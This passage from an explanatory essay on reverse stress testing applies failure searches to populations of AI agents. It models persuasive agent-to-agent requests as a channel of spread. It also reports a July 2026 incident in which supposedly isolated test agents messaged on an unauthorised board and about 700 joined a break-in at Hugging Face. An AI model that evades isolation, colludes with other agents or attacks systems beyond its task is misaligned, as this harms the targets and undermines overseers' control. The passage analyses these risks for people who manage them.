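*DreamTest* also identifies two ways to overstate the number of failures. A failure recorded during training may be out of date because the agent has since learned to handle that situation. A search that starts from recorded failures may also just find them again. Rerunning every situation with the finished agent and counting only new failures corrects both problems. The same precaution makes sense for language-model agents whenever a developer updates the model.

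*CART* (2026), which is unrelated to the decision-tree algorithm, tested agents that use tools. Its adaptive search found many failures where fixed tests found almost none. The paper treats such results as a map of weak points, not as an estimate of how common failures are.

These studies mostly test whether an agent or a team completes its task. A cascade through a large population with conflicting interests is harder to search for, because one agent's successful response, such as B calling in its loan, may be a shock to the next agent.

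### Grouping runs by their path

Once a search has found hundreds of failing runs, someone has to work out how many different kinds of failure they contain. Lee and colleagues sorted their near-collisions by hand and found that few had a single cause. An end-state label is quicker but can hide important differences. Suppose four runs of a cascade model all end with ten failed firms:

| Run | Failed by day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 20 |
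|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

A threshold on the final number would not distinguish the four runs, but their paths differ. The distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each date. Runs 1 and 3 are 1.4 apart, as are runs 2 and 4, while every other pair is at least 9.7 apart, so a clustering algorithm would put them in two groups, the sudden collapses and the slow ones. Only buffers that existed beforehand could have helped in the sudden collapses, while a supervisor had more than a week to step in during the slow ones.

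*Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery* (Steinmann, 2018) builds a method on this idea. It gives the example of one output that stays constant and another that swings around the same value. The two have the same average but different maximums, and if the analyst compares them at a single date, the result depends on the date.

His method clusters the runs by their paths, then applies a rule-finding algorithm such as PRIM to each cluster to find the starting assumptions that lead to it. He tested it on three models. Two of them, of an insect population and an oscillating chemical reaction, have boundaries between kinds of behaviour that can be derived mathematically, and the method recovered these reasonably well. The third, of shale gas, was too complex for this check, but the method still found assumptions that predicted different kinds of path.

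Clustering still requires subjective judgement, despite Steinmann's claim that it removes it. An analyst chooses which output to follow, how to measure the distance between paths, and how many clusters to accept. The distance measure used here would put two otherwise identical collapses in different groups if one started ten days after the other. Someone also has to decide which clusters count as failures.

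Runs with similar paths can also have different causes. Ten firms may fail at once because they shared a supplier or because they all sold the same asset. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups the failures of language-model agents by cause instead of by path, and describes each group. An analyst studying a cascade could group runs by path to see how much time there is to act, and by cause to see what to change.

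### When real agents respond differently

All these searches assume that the simulator's agents respond as real ones would. Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors have no noise and that pilots obey every instruction perfectly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. They also left out the earlier alerts that tell pilots about nearby traffic. They think this omission makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft more likely in the simulator than in reality. Assuming perfect obedience could have the opposite effect, because a real pilot who ignores an instruction may cause a near-collision that no search of this simulator can find.

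Errors in the responses can also change which failure looks most likely. Suppose the two steps with probability 0.9 in the second sequence are lenders calling in their loans. If real lenders do so only half the time, the probability of the sequence drops from 0.0081 to $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0025$, and the first sequence becomes twice as likely as the second. The second remains more likely only if each lender has more than about a 71 percent chance of calling in its loan.

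An optimiser makes such errors more serious. If the simulated agents react foolishly in some unusual situation, a search for failures will tend to find that situation, because it is an easy way to cause damage. The most damaging failure in the results may therefore be the least realistic, so the agents' behaviour in that run is worth checking first.

Language models may only partly solve this problem. An analyst can put the same model that a firm uses into the simulator, but its responses to trouble may not carry over to other models. *Hell or High Water* (2025) tested how language agents cope when a tool stops working, and found that they couldn't reliably switch to a backup plan, even when the error message included an instruction to try a different tool. Two otherwise similar models behaved markedly differently. The models it tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now old, and newer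 ones may recover better, which is also a reason to repeat the search when the agents change.

When nobody knows how the agents will respond, an analyst can search over their rules of behaviour as well as the model's numerical inputs. In *Using Evolutionary Model Discovery to Develop Robust Policies*, Isherwood, Koehler and Slater note that analysts of agent-based models usually keep their original set of rules, although real people may behave differently. Their approach explores other plausible rules using genetic algorithms and genetic programming, which combines and alters pieces of computer code. In the three-firm example, B might call in its loan after any loss at A, only after a large one, or only once another lender has done so. As with the switches between versions of a model in scenario discovery, B's actual rule is worth finding out only if it affects whether C fails.

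## Checking a result and acting on it

If a search finds a route to failure through B, C should check that the route could occur outside the model and that the search has not missed a worse one before cutting its lending. Five mistakes are common, and each has recognizable signs.

| Mistake | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The failure exists only in the model | It disappears when one of the model's rules changes | Change the model's structure or use a second model |
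| One scenario stands for many | New starting points lead to different scenarios that are about as plausible | Report several scenarios side by side |
| Somebody chose a convenient scenario | It blames something that nobody at the firm could have changed | Have independent experts challenge the choice and the path |
| The search stopped early | The results were still improving at the end | Plant a known failure, or repeat with another search method |
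| An important channel is missing | Only an absurd shock causes a failure | Compare the model with past incidents |

### Failures that exist only in the model

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how often a failure in one simulator also occurs in others. They used three driving simulators to search for roads on which lane-keeping software failed. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same software kept the car in its lane in one simulator but not in the other two.

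They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three simulators. On average, 47 percent of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the other two. When they searched in two simulators separately and kept only the failures that occurred in both, 65 percent also occurred in the third. A search that ran every road in both simulators from the start reached 70 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from requiring failures to occur in a second simulator. Some of it was automatic, because those failures then had to occur in only one more simulator to count as valid.

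The results behind the averages vary widely. With the same pair of simulators, 99 percent of the failures passed for one lane-keeping system and only 25 percent for another. Even a failure that occurs in all three simulators may come from a simplification they share.

An analyst with only one model can change its rules instead. In the three-firm example, the smallest shock that brings down C costs B £4 million and C £1 million, but this assumes that C recovers nothing when B fails. If C recovers a share $r$ of its £5 million loan, B's failure costs it only $5(1-r)$ million, and the total shock needed is

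$$4 + \big(6 - 5(1-r)\big) = 5 + 5r$$

Hitting C directly takes a £6 million shock, so the route through B needs the smallest shock only if C recovers less than 20 percent of what it lent B. C can look up what lenders have recovered from firms like B, which is much easier than forecasting a cascade.

### Choosing which failures to report

A search may find dozens of failures, and a report that presents only one can make that one look like the only danger. Hurlin and colleagues propose describing every scenario on the short list by the same three things: how far the capital ratio falls, how plausible the scenario is, and which few factors are furthest from normal. The list of factors helps a board notice when a war in one scenario and a trade dispute in another reduce capital through the same rise in interest rates.

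A scenario chosen for convenience is harder to detect because it may still be sound. Suppose a lender finds three ways it could fail, all about equally plausible: a distant war, a collapse in commercial property, and a run by its depositors. The last two raise awkward questions about whom it lends to and how it funds itself. If its report describes only the war, the report may be accurate, but nobody will have to change anything. The lender can guard against this by writing down its selection rule before the search starts and recording which scenarios it rejects and why.

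Independent experts can then go through the path step by step and say what would stop it. They should have to name the step that would not happen, since people easily dismiss an extreme scenario as implausible without saying why. It also helps to ask a few of them, before they see any results, how the system could fail. If they name a route that the model can't represent, the model is probably missing an important channel.

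An analyst can also test for missing channels by listing past failures and checking whether the model could have produced each one. A model in which banks lose capital but never face a run could not reproduce the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, however long the search. Many banks in the ECB's exercise had a milder form of this problem, because their models barely connected losses of capital to losses of cash. The test is fair only for incidents that the modeller did not use to build the model, and it can't reveal a channel that has never caused an incident.

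### Whether the search looked hard enough

A simple first check is to plot the best result so far against the number of runs. Sorokin and colleagues similarly tracked a score for how good and how varied their results were. The score was still rising slowly at the end of the two-simulator searches, but it soon levelled off in the single-simulator searches, and they concluded that more time would probably not have helped those. But a flat curve can also mean that a search is stuck, so the analyst should repeat it from other starting points and with a different method.

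Two independent searches can also show roughly how many failures both missed. Suppose one finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. The second search found half of the first one's failures. If it also found half of all failures, its 15 imply a total of about 30, of which the two searches together found 25. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. For failures, the estimate is usually too low, because both searches tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones.

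Planting a known failure tests the search more directly. Someone other than the analyst picks five of the 100 firms in a network and changes their debts so that their joint failure brings down the rest. The analyst then runs the usual search without knowing which five. They do this with 20 different groups. If the search finds all 20, it probably misses fewer than 14 percent of failures like these. If it finds only 12, then finding no such group in the real network is weak evidence that none exists.

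Ter Horst and colleagues also used planted failures, in the form of artificial shapes, to compare PRIM with decision trees. Their full set has eight shapes, and analysts can add irrelevant factors, up to a total of 30 factors, to test whether an algorithm still finds the few that matter. If an algorithm recovers the shapes less well than established methods do, analysts improve it before using it on a policy model.

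A planted failure tests the search but not the model, because the search could find all 20 groups of firms even if the model left out the most dangerous channel.

### What finding no failure shows

The calculation for the firm with 30 disaster-free years also works for model runs. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the chance of failure is about $3/n$, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 runs. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains that other confidence levels need a different number in place of the 3. At 99 percent, that number is 4.6, and the limit for 3,000 runs rises to about 0.15 percent.

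The limit is not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can make an event nobody has observed look more common than it is. The review also notes that the rule applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 runs began with the failure of a large bank, the limit for those runs is 2 percent, which is much less reassuring than the limit for all 3,000.

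*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking two questions when a trial reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied for how long. The same questions apply to a simulation. Runs that end after 10 days can't show a collapse on day 20. Run length also affects what the limit means. If each run covers a year, the limit is 0.1 percent a year, but if each covers a single day, the limit is 0.1 percent a day, which adds up to about 31 percent over a year.

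The runs must also be independent. If an analyst builds 10 random networks and runs each 300 times, the 3,000 runs provide a lot of information about those 10 networks but little about others. Even if none of the 10 fails in any run, as many as 26 percent of all such networks could still be prone to failure.

Above all, the limit holds only for the distribution that the runs came from. If the dangerous conditions are up to ten times as likely in reality as in the model, the limit rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If the model never produces those conditions, the runs can't establish a limit.

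A directed search gives no such limit even if the distribution is right, because it doesn't draw its runs at random. It may spend all 3,000 on one corner of the model. Planted failures can still give its silence some meaning. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the model contains a certain kind of failure, and the search finds 60 percent of planted failures of that kind. If it then finds nothing in the real model, the chance that a failure is there is

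$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

If the search found 95 percent of planted failures, the figure would be about 5 percent. Both figures are about whether the model contains a failure, not how often it would happen.

### Turning a finding into a decision

If the route through B survives the checks, C has several ways to respond.

| Response | What C could do | How it could go wrong |
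|---|---|---|
| A limit | Lend B no more than £4 million | C gives up some profitable lending every year |
| A warning indicator | Stop renewing loans once B's buffer falls below £2 million | B may fail before C can react |
| A change of design | Require B to put up collateral | The collateral may lose value in the same crisis |
| A prepared response | Have C's owners commit £2 million in case B fails | The owners may be short of money too |

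The choice between an indicator and a limit depends largely on how quickly the failure develops. An indicator is useful in a slow collapse but not in one that is over within a day, whereas a limit works even if nobody notices the trouble coming. It also helps if a response doesn't depend on what others do in the crisis. According to the ECB, early warning meets this condition, while selling assets and raising capital do not. Sixty percent of its banks listed early warning among their planned actions.

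An indicator also needs an action decided in advance. Otherwise C may watch B's buffer shrink and spend the remaining time discussing what to do.

### The break-even probability

Some responses cost enough that C would want to know whether they are worth it. Suppose a control costs £2 million a year and would prevent a loss of £500 million. On average it pays for itself if the yearly probability of the loss, $p$, satisfies

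$$p \times 500 > 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{2}{500} = 0.4\%$$

A break-even probability of 0.4 percent a year means one event in 250 years on average. If the control works only half the time, the break-even probability doubles to 0.8 percent. A cheaper control lowers it. For example, a written emergency plan that costs £50,000 a year and would save £50 million if the event happened pays for itself if the event's annual probability is above 0.1 percent.

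The calculation requires the size of the loss, which is hard to forecast. But a reverse stress test starts from a stated minimum loss, and that minimum is enough to show that a control is worth its cost. If the loss would be at least £500 million, the break-even probability is at most 0.4 percent. The break-even probability may be even lower for a firm that the loss would bankrupt, because the firm can reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

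A sceptic could fairly object that these tests bring probability back in, and some practitioners openly acknowledge it. In S&P Global's (2021) blog post on how banks use the tests, what managers do about each scenario depends on how likely it is.

As with the city's recycling plant, the defence is that comparing a probability with a threshold can be easier than estimating it. Someone who thinks the chance is between 1 and 10 percent can't usefully forecast the average loss, because it could be anything from £5 million to £50 million a year, but they should clearly buy the control. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running risk analysis backward, by asking what people would have to believe to prefer one option over another. In their terrorism insurance example, renewing the law saved taxpayers money under such a wide range of assumptions that people could disagree about future attacks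 and Congresses and still reach the same answer.

The defence fails when the plausible range includes the break-even point, as it often will for rare disasters. By the rule of three, a firm would need about 750 years without a failure to show that the yearly chance is below 0.4 percent. One failure in 30 years would be only weak evidence that the chance is higher, because even at exactly 0.4 percent there would be an 11 percent chance of at least one failure in that time.

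Simulation can fill the gap only if the model is accurate enough about how likely the dangerous conditions are. After 3,000 clean runs of a year each, the limit is 0.1 percent, a quarter of the 0.4 percent break-even point. If the dangerous conditions could be more than four times as likely in reality as in the model, the limit is no longer below break-even. An error of that size would be hard to rule out for a model of a system with no track record.

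The firm still has to decide, and it can compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose the chance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 2 percent. At 0.05 percent, the control costs an average of £1.75 million a year more than it saves. At 2 percent, it saves an average of £8 million a year more than it costs. That favours buying the control, but if the top of the range were 0.7 percent, the second figure would be only £1.5 million, which would favour going without it. The decision then depends on a judgement about the top of the range, which may be as hard to defend as the forecast the firm was trying to avoid.

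### Plans that changed after a search

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's water plan is a well-documented case of a search that led to a decision. After RAND's analysts found the three conditions under which the 2005 plan became too expensive, they compared several ways to change it. These included fixed 25-year schedules with more investment and adaptive plans, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold.

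| Plan | Runs with high costs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan | Nearly 120 |
| The 2005 plan with five-yearly checks | About 30 |
| The 2005 plan with checks, more recycling and more storage of water from wet years | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these. Almost all of the improvement came from the checks every five years, which required no extra upfront investment. A fixed plan with every proposed investment would have removed nearly all of the high-cost runs, but it would have been harder to carry out. Lempert and colleagues ranked the plans by difficulty because they had no better cost data, so nobody could calculate a break-even probability for them.

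The improvement from 120 to 25 comes from RAND's model and assumes that the agency checks on time and then acts. A real agency might put off an expensive project when the threshold is reached. RAND is also the source of this account. It is still good evidence that a search can change a plan, because the agency responded to a specific weakness by adding a specific indicator and investments. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis also helped win support from people who doubted climate change, which makes sense if they only had to agree on what to do if the climate turned dry.

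The terrorism insurance case is weaker evidence of influence. Congress renewed the law, but it might have done so without RAND's analysis. The search for near-collisions between aircraft provides no stronger evidence, because the developers were already working on the fault in how three aircraft coordinate.

The ECB's published results don't show whether any banks changed their plans because of the test. They list what banks would do if their scenario happened, and they don't name individual banks. Some banks may well have changed their lending or funding without announcing it. The PRA describes reverse stress testing as a way to make a firm more aware of the weaknesses in its business model, and there may be no public evidence of that greater awareness.

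Supervisors could collect better evidence with little effort by asking each bank to record its limits and emergency plans before the test, then asking a year later what had changed and why. Even an anonymous count would show how often the exercise leads banks to change their limits or plans.

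## Running the search on a population of AI agents

Suppose 1,000 AI agents order supplies and pay invoices for different companies. Most run on the same language model, and they share some software, read documents written by other agents, and send each other messages. Their operators want to know what could make 200 of them send money or data to the wrong place within a day. Nobody has the records needed to forecast the loss, but an analyst can still search for the conditions that would produce it.

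### What the model has to include

The analyst first has to specify five things:

- **The agents.** What can each one do without a person's approval?
- **Shared models and services.** Which agents would get the same fault at the same time?
- **Channels of spread.** How can a failure in one agent reach another?
- **Responses.** What do the agents, and the people in charge of them, do once trouble starts?
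- **The failure threshold.** What outcome counts as failure?

For AI agents, the threshold might be an amount of money, a number of failed agents, hours without a service, or a single leak of medical records. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, keep different kinds of harm separate because they see no defensible exchange rate between, say, a leaked record and a lost dollar. They also separate reversible from irreversible harm. For reversible harm, they compare what the agents could do with what the controls could stop or reverse. For irreversible harm, they set a maximum probability. An analyst who follows them needs a threshold for each kind of harm, and probably a separate search for each.

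Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but their work is preliminary and doesn't represent the Fed's views. They chose all their parameters for illustration and say that estimating the real values is the central open problem. Their framework is therefore more useful for deciding what to include in a model than for predicting what will happen.

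### What carries over from banks

Nagaraj and Lee compare the tools of bank risk management with possible counterparts for AI agents. These are some of their entries:

| Bank practice | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams to build, check and audit | The same division of work | Yes |
| Independent experts who challenge a model | Testers who try to make the agents misbehave | Partly, because real attackers adapt |
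| Expected loss as a product of three factors | Expected harm as a product of three factors | In structure, but the factors rise together |
| Reverse stress testing | A search for what would cause a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more |
| Spreading risk over many borrowers | Spreading work over many agents | No, if the agents share a model |
| Capital to absorb losses | Limits on what agents can do | No, because some harm is irreversible |

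Reverse stress testing matters more because it suits cases where nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which is arguably the normal situation with AI agents.

The three factors of expected harm are the chance of a harmful action, its severity, and how far it reaches. If an agent has a chance $h$ of doing something harmful at each of $T$ steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is

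$$1 - (1-h)^T$$

With a 0.1 percent chance per step, this comes to 9.5 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. (Nagaraj and Lee write that the chance grows more than in proportion to the number of steps when $h$ is small. By their own formula it grows slightly less, to 18.1 percent over 200 steps.)

The factors rise together because an attacker can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from reviewers, and gain access to more systems, all at once. In one simulation, the expected loss was 2.1 times what an analyst would get by multiplying the three factors' averages. Attacks occurred in only 3 percent of episodes but triggered 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of episodes. The exact figures depend on the chosen parameters, but it makes sense to concentrate the search on attacks if the factors are linked in this way.

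They also argue that only prevention or less dependence on a shared model can reduce the worst irreversible losses, and that monitoring can't. This follows largely from their assumption that review comes too late to stop an irreversible action. They count requiring a person to approve each large payment before it goes out as prevention, so they aren't arguing against human review in general.

### One fault in a shared model

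A shared model can make a population much more dangerous without changing its average loss. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail on an average day, and a day with 200 failures is practically impossible. If they all fail together because of a fault in their shared model, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 fail on one day in a hundred.

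Nagaraj and Lee measure this with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. Let a shared fault with probability $p_s$ cost each agent an amount $M$, on top of an average loss $\mu$ from independent causes. In a very large population, the average loss per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases is

$$\frac{M p_s}{0.05} + \mu$$

as long as the shared fault is no more common than 5 percent. With $M = 1$, $p_s = 3$ percent and $\mu = 0.15$, this is 0.75, compared with an overall average of 0.18. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more agents on the same model won't bring the figure down. Without the shared fault, it would approach 0.15 as the population grew.

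Whether using several models helps depends on the failure threshold. Suppose the 1,000 agents are split equally among four models, and each model has an independent 1 percent chance of a fault on any day.

| Failure means that at least | One shared model | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| 200 agents fail | 1% | 3.9% |
| 500 agents fail | 1% | 0.06% |

Splitting the agents across four models makes a failure of 200 agents almost four times as likely, because a fault in any one model is enough to cause it. The split also makes a failure of 500 agents much less likely, but this benefit shrinks if the models have similar training data or run in the same data centre, since their faults are no longer independent.

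### Two ways to spread

A failure can also start in one agent and spread to others. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish two channels. In the technical one, an attacker who controls one agent uses a shared password or shared software to take over another. In the other, the compromised agent sends a second agent a request made to look authorised. The second agent, though not compromised itself, carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions.

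Let each agent have on average $c$ technical contacts and $c'$ contacts it can send messages to. If $q$ is the chance that a failure passes along a technical contact, and $p$ the chance that a request persuades its recipient, the branching ratio is

$$R = cq + c'p$$

With 4 technical contacts at 0.15 each and 5 persuasive contacts at 0.10 each,

$$R = 4 \times 0.15 + 5 \times 0.10 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$$

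Spread through each channel alone would die out, but together the channels can sustain a cascade. A security team that measured only the technical channel would get 0.6 and conclude that the population was safe. That mistake is easy to make because isolating networks and protecting passwords are established practices, but they do little to stop persuasive messages.

A ratio above one doesn't mean that every agent fails. In a large population with random contacts, the share $S$ that fails in a cascade that takes off satisfies

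$$S = 1 - e^{-RS}$$

Suppose each failed agent initially passes the failure to an average of $R$ others, and let $S$ be the share of agents that eventually fail if the failure spreads widely. An agent escapes only if no failed contact passes the failure on, which has probability $e^{-RS}$, so $S = 1 - e^{-RS}$. For $R = 1.1$, $S$ is about 18 percent. The chance that a failure in one random agent spreads widely is also about 18 percent. Otherwise, it dies out after reaching relatively few agents.

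### When nobody knows the chances

The values 0.15 and 0.10 are made up, and real ones would be hard to measure. If an analyst can only narrow $q$ to between 0.05 and 0.25 and $p$ to between 0.05 and 0.20, the branching ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.0. At the low end, one initial failure leads to about 1.8 failures on average, including itself. At the high end, the simple sum grows without limit, and in a finite population about 80 percent of the agents fail if the cascade takes off. The forecast therefore ranges from about two failed agents to about 800, which is too wide to be of much use.

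The boundary between the two outcomes is still exact within the model:

$$4q + 5p = 1$$

If $q$ is 0.05, the cascade can take off once persuasion succeeds more than 16 percent of the time, and if $q$ is 0.15, the threshold falls to 8 percent. Above a $q$ of about 0.19, the cascade can take off at every value of $p$ in the range. About three quarters of the combinations in the two ranges lie above the boundary. As with the runs of the Inland Empire water plan, that share isn't a probability.

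The operators can act on the boundary without knowing $q$ or $p$. If they limit each agent to an average of two contacts of each kind, the ratio is at most

$$2 \times 0.25 + 2 \times 0.20 = 0.9$$

so the cascade dies out everywhere in the range. Limiting only the messages wouldn't guarantee this, since four technical contacts at 0.25 already bring the ratio to one. Of course, agents with fewer contacts may also be less useful, and the operators would have to weigh that cost.

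These conclusions depend on the structure of the model as well as on the two ranges. Adding the two channels assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure in both ways. Nagaraj and Lee also consider an agent that can pass on only the persuasive request. The ratio is then the larger of the two, 0.6 in this example, and one technical break-in leads to five failures on average instead of possibly starting a spread that keeps growing. Under this version, no combination of values in the two ranges gives a ratio above one. Finding out what a persuaded agent can do next may therefore be more useful than a better estimate of $q$ or $p$. Nagaraj and Lee think a persuaded agent can usually spread both kinds of failure if the agents share a workspace, because the harmful action may itself be to write something that others read.

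The averages can also hide a few highly connected agents. Suppose 90 percent of the agents have two technical contacts each and 10 percent have 22. The average is still four, but a spreading failure reaches a well-connected agent more than half the time, because those agents have more than half of the contacts. Each failure can then spread to 12 further contacts on average, so at $q = 0.15$ the technical channel alone has a ratio of 1.8. The limit of two contacts protects the population only if no agent has many more than two.

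Dividing the agents into separate groups also helps, but only if the division covers both channels. At a ratio of 2, a single failure can reach about 80 percent of an undivided population, 20 percent with four isolated groups, and 5 percent with 16. If the groups can still message each other, a failure can spread between them. Division also doesn't contain an attacker who breaks into all the groups at once.

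### Working back from 200 failures

A fault in a shared model can start many failures at once, which then spread. The operators can therefore ask how many agents would have to fail at the outset for the total to reach 200 of the 1,000. If a share $g$ fails at the start, the final share $S$ satisfies a slightly longer equation, which Nagaraj and Lee use for a related problem:

$$S = 1 - (1-g)\,e^{-RS}$$

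Solving for $g$ gives

$$g = 1 - (1-S)\,e^{RS}$$

With $S$ set at 20 percent, these are the smallest initial failures that reach the threshold:

| Branching ratio | Situation | Agents that must fail at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Lowest values in both ranges | 125 |
| 0.6 | Technical channel only | 98 |
| 0.9 | Two contacts of each kind, highest values | 42 |
| 1.1 | Both channels, original example | About 3 |

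A team that ignored persuasion would think 98 agents had to fail at the start, when about three could be enough. The figure of three is rough because chance matters a lot with so few agents. Above a ratio of about 1.12, even one agent can set off a large enough cascade, though most single failures still die out.

The limit on contacts raises the required shock from about three agents to at least 42. A shock that large is still possible if the developer first tests each update of the shared model on 5 percent of the agents. A bad update would then hit 50 agents at once, and at a ratio of 0.9 it would spread to about 220. The operators might start with 2 percent instead, or stop the trial group from messaging the rest.

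### Agents that follow each other

So far the agents pass failures on at a fixed rate. They may also change what they do because of what the others are doing. Nagaraj and Lee let each agent's harm equal its own part plus a fraction $\lambda$ of the average harm of the others. If the agent's own part averages $\mu$, the population's average becomes

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\mu = 0.15$, the average is 0.17 if the agents follow each other weakly ($\lambda = 0.1$) and 0.375 if they follow each other strongly ($\lambda = 0.6$). If $\lambda$ jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 in a crisis, harm more than doubles everywhere at once, even if every agent runs on a different model.

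Nagaraj and Lee describe the idea that AI agents follow each other more under stress as an untested conjecture. They cite experiments in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task from a study of finance professionals. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals, and copied the crowd less often. Telling the models to maximise profit made them copy more when copying was profitable. An analyst should therefore vary the agents' instructions as well as the model.

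Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested something closer to a bank run. They gave 30 AI investors shares in an imaginary fund, while another 20 shares belonged to investors who never sold. An investor who left early got 1 for each share. One who stayed got

$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

where $W$ is the number who left and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. The 1.25 is there because the fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay those who left. At $\theta = 0.6$, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 leave, and about 0.79 if the other 29 all leave. Below a $\theta$ of 0.5 it is best to leave whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 it is best to stay. In between, the best choice depends on the others.

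Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of investor. The first used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error, and trained for 500,000 rounds in each of 25 separate runs. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a description of the game and reasoned about it. The 30 language-model investors were separate copies with the same instructions, and Anand and colleagues ran the experiment three times.

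| Condition | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows $\theta$ | All leave below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between leaving and staying at intermediate values |
| The fund may pay nothing at all | Mostly leave, even when the economy is strong | Almost no change |
| Each gets a slightly different, imprecise reading of $\theta$ | Leave too often when the readings are very imprecise | Use much the same cut-off |

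In the second condition, $\theta$ was the chance that the fund would pay out, so the average return from staying was unchanged. The Q-learning investors left because each occasional zero return lowered their learned value for staying, and once they no longer stayed, they had little chance to correct it. The language models compared average returns and ignored the added risk, but they had difficulty guessing what the others would do. At $\theta = 0.55$, some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave, although all had the same instructions.

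In a search for runs on a healthy fund, the type of investor agent therefore matters as much as the state of the economy. A search that used only language models would miss the most extreme run in these experiments, and one that used only Q-learning would miss the unpredictable partial runs. The analyst can include the type of agent as a switch in the search, as in scenario discovery.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how often such runs would happen. The investors in each game decided once and simultaneously, so none could see others leave and follow them, and the language models were given the payoff formula. The version of R1 is also from 2025, and newer models may reason differently. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary published by the ECB, suggests that regulators may need circuit breakers to slow withdrawals.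 Only one of the four researchers works at the ECB, and the views are their own. The summary also describes Q-learning investors as unresponsive to private readings of the economy, whereas the full paper found that imprecise readings made them leave more often. Analysts modelling such investors should rely on the full paper.

### The incident of July 2026

The best-known failure of a large group of real agents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

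It is tempting to calculate a branching ratio from these numbers. If the attack began with a few agents and spread by contact, the equation for $S$ gives a ratio of about 1.5 for a final share of 58 percent. But other explanations fit the same count:

| Agents that would have joined without any contact | Branching ratio that gives about 700 in total |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 |
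| 58% | 0 |

In the last row, the agents joined because they were similar and faced the same task, and the messages did not change how many took part. The three cases need different precautions. Cutting off communication would have prevented nearly all of the attack in the first case and none of it in the last. Nagaraj and Lee likewise note that, among AI agents in general, a shared cause, contagion and mutual imitation can all produce similar totals.

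The message count isn't enough to estimate $p$ either. An analyst would need to know how many agents read an invitation to join, how many of those refused, and how many would have joined anyway. Detailed logs could help by showing which messages each agent had read before it joined. A controlled experiment would be better. In a secure copy of the test, researchers could block the board for a random half of the groups and compare how many agents misbehaved with and without it.

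Even a perfect measurement would describe only one developer's agents on one unusual task, and would reveal little about how often such attacks happen. If a developer had run 100 comparable tests and one had ended this way, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate would be about 0.03 to 5.4 percent, a factor of about 200. The 1,200 agents don't count as 1,200 separate observations, because they were all part of one event.

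The incident is more useful for checking whether a model is missing channels between agents. A model that assumed the agents were isolated would have included no contacts between them, and so would have had a branching ratio of zero. An analyst should include a run in which supposedly isolated agents find a way to communicate, even though nobody can say how likely that is.

### Written scenarios and official tests

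Experts can also look for channels by writing scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) does this for an electricity grid and a social welfare system. It focuses on *emergent* behaviour, which arises from the agents' interaction and can't be deduced from studying each agent separately. If it is right that such behaviour is a major source of risk, testing agents one at a time before release won't be enough.

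In the electricity scenario, trading agents copy each other and make prices unstable, or keep prices high without agreeing to. Agents of different kinds can also make the market chaotic, which is another reason to doubt that using varied models always makes a system safer. In the welfare scenario, agents end up with an implicit system of scoring people. A count of failed agents would miss this harm, because every agent might be working normally. The threshold would have to be set on something like the number of people wrongly refused help.

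An analyst can use qualitative scenarios like these to decide which kinds of behaviour to put in the model, but not to estimate how much copying it takes to destabilise a market. Darius and colleagues also developed a way to draw the agents and their connections, which should make it easier for others to spot anything missing.

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and financial regulators, called for stress tests specific to AI. The Bank of England replied in April 2026. Its work on AI and financial stability includes simulations of *herding*, in which many AI agents make the same trades at the same time.

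In a forward test, the Bank of England might ask firms what they would lose if a widely used model started giving bad advice. A reverse test might look for the models, instructions and information that would make half of a fund's investors leave within a week.

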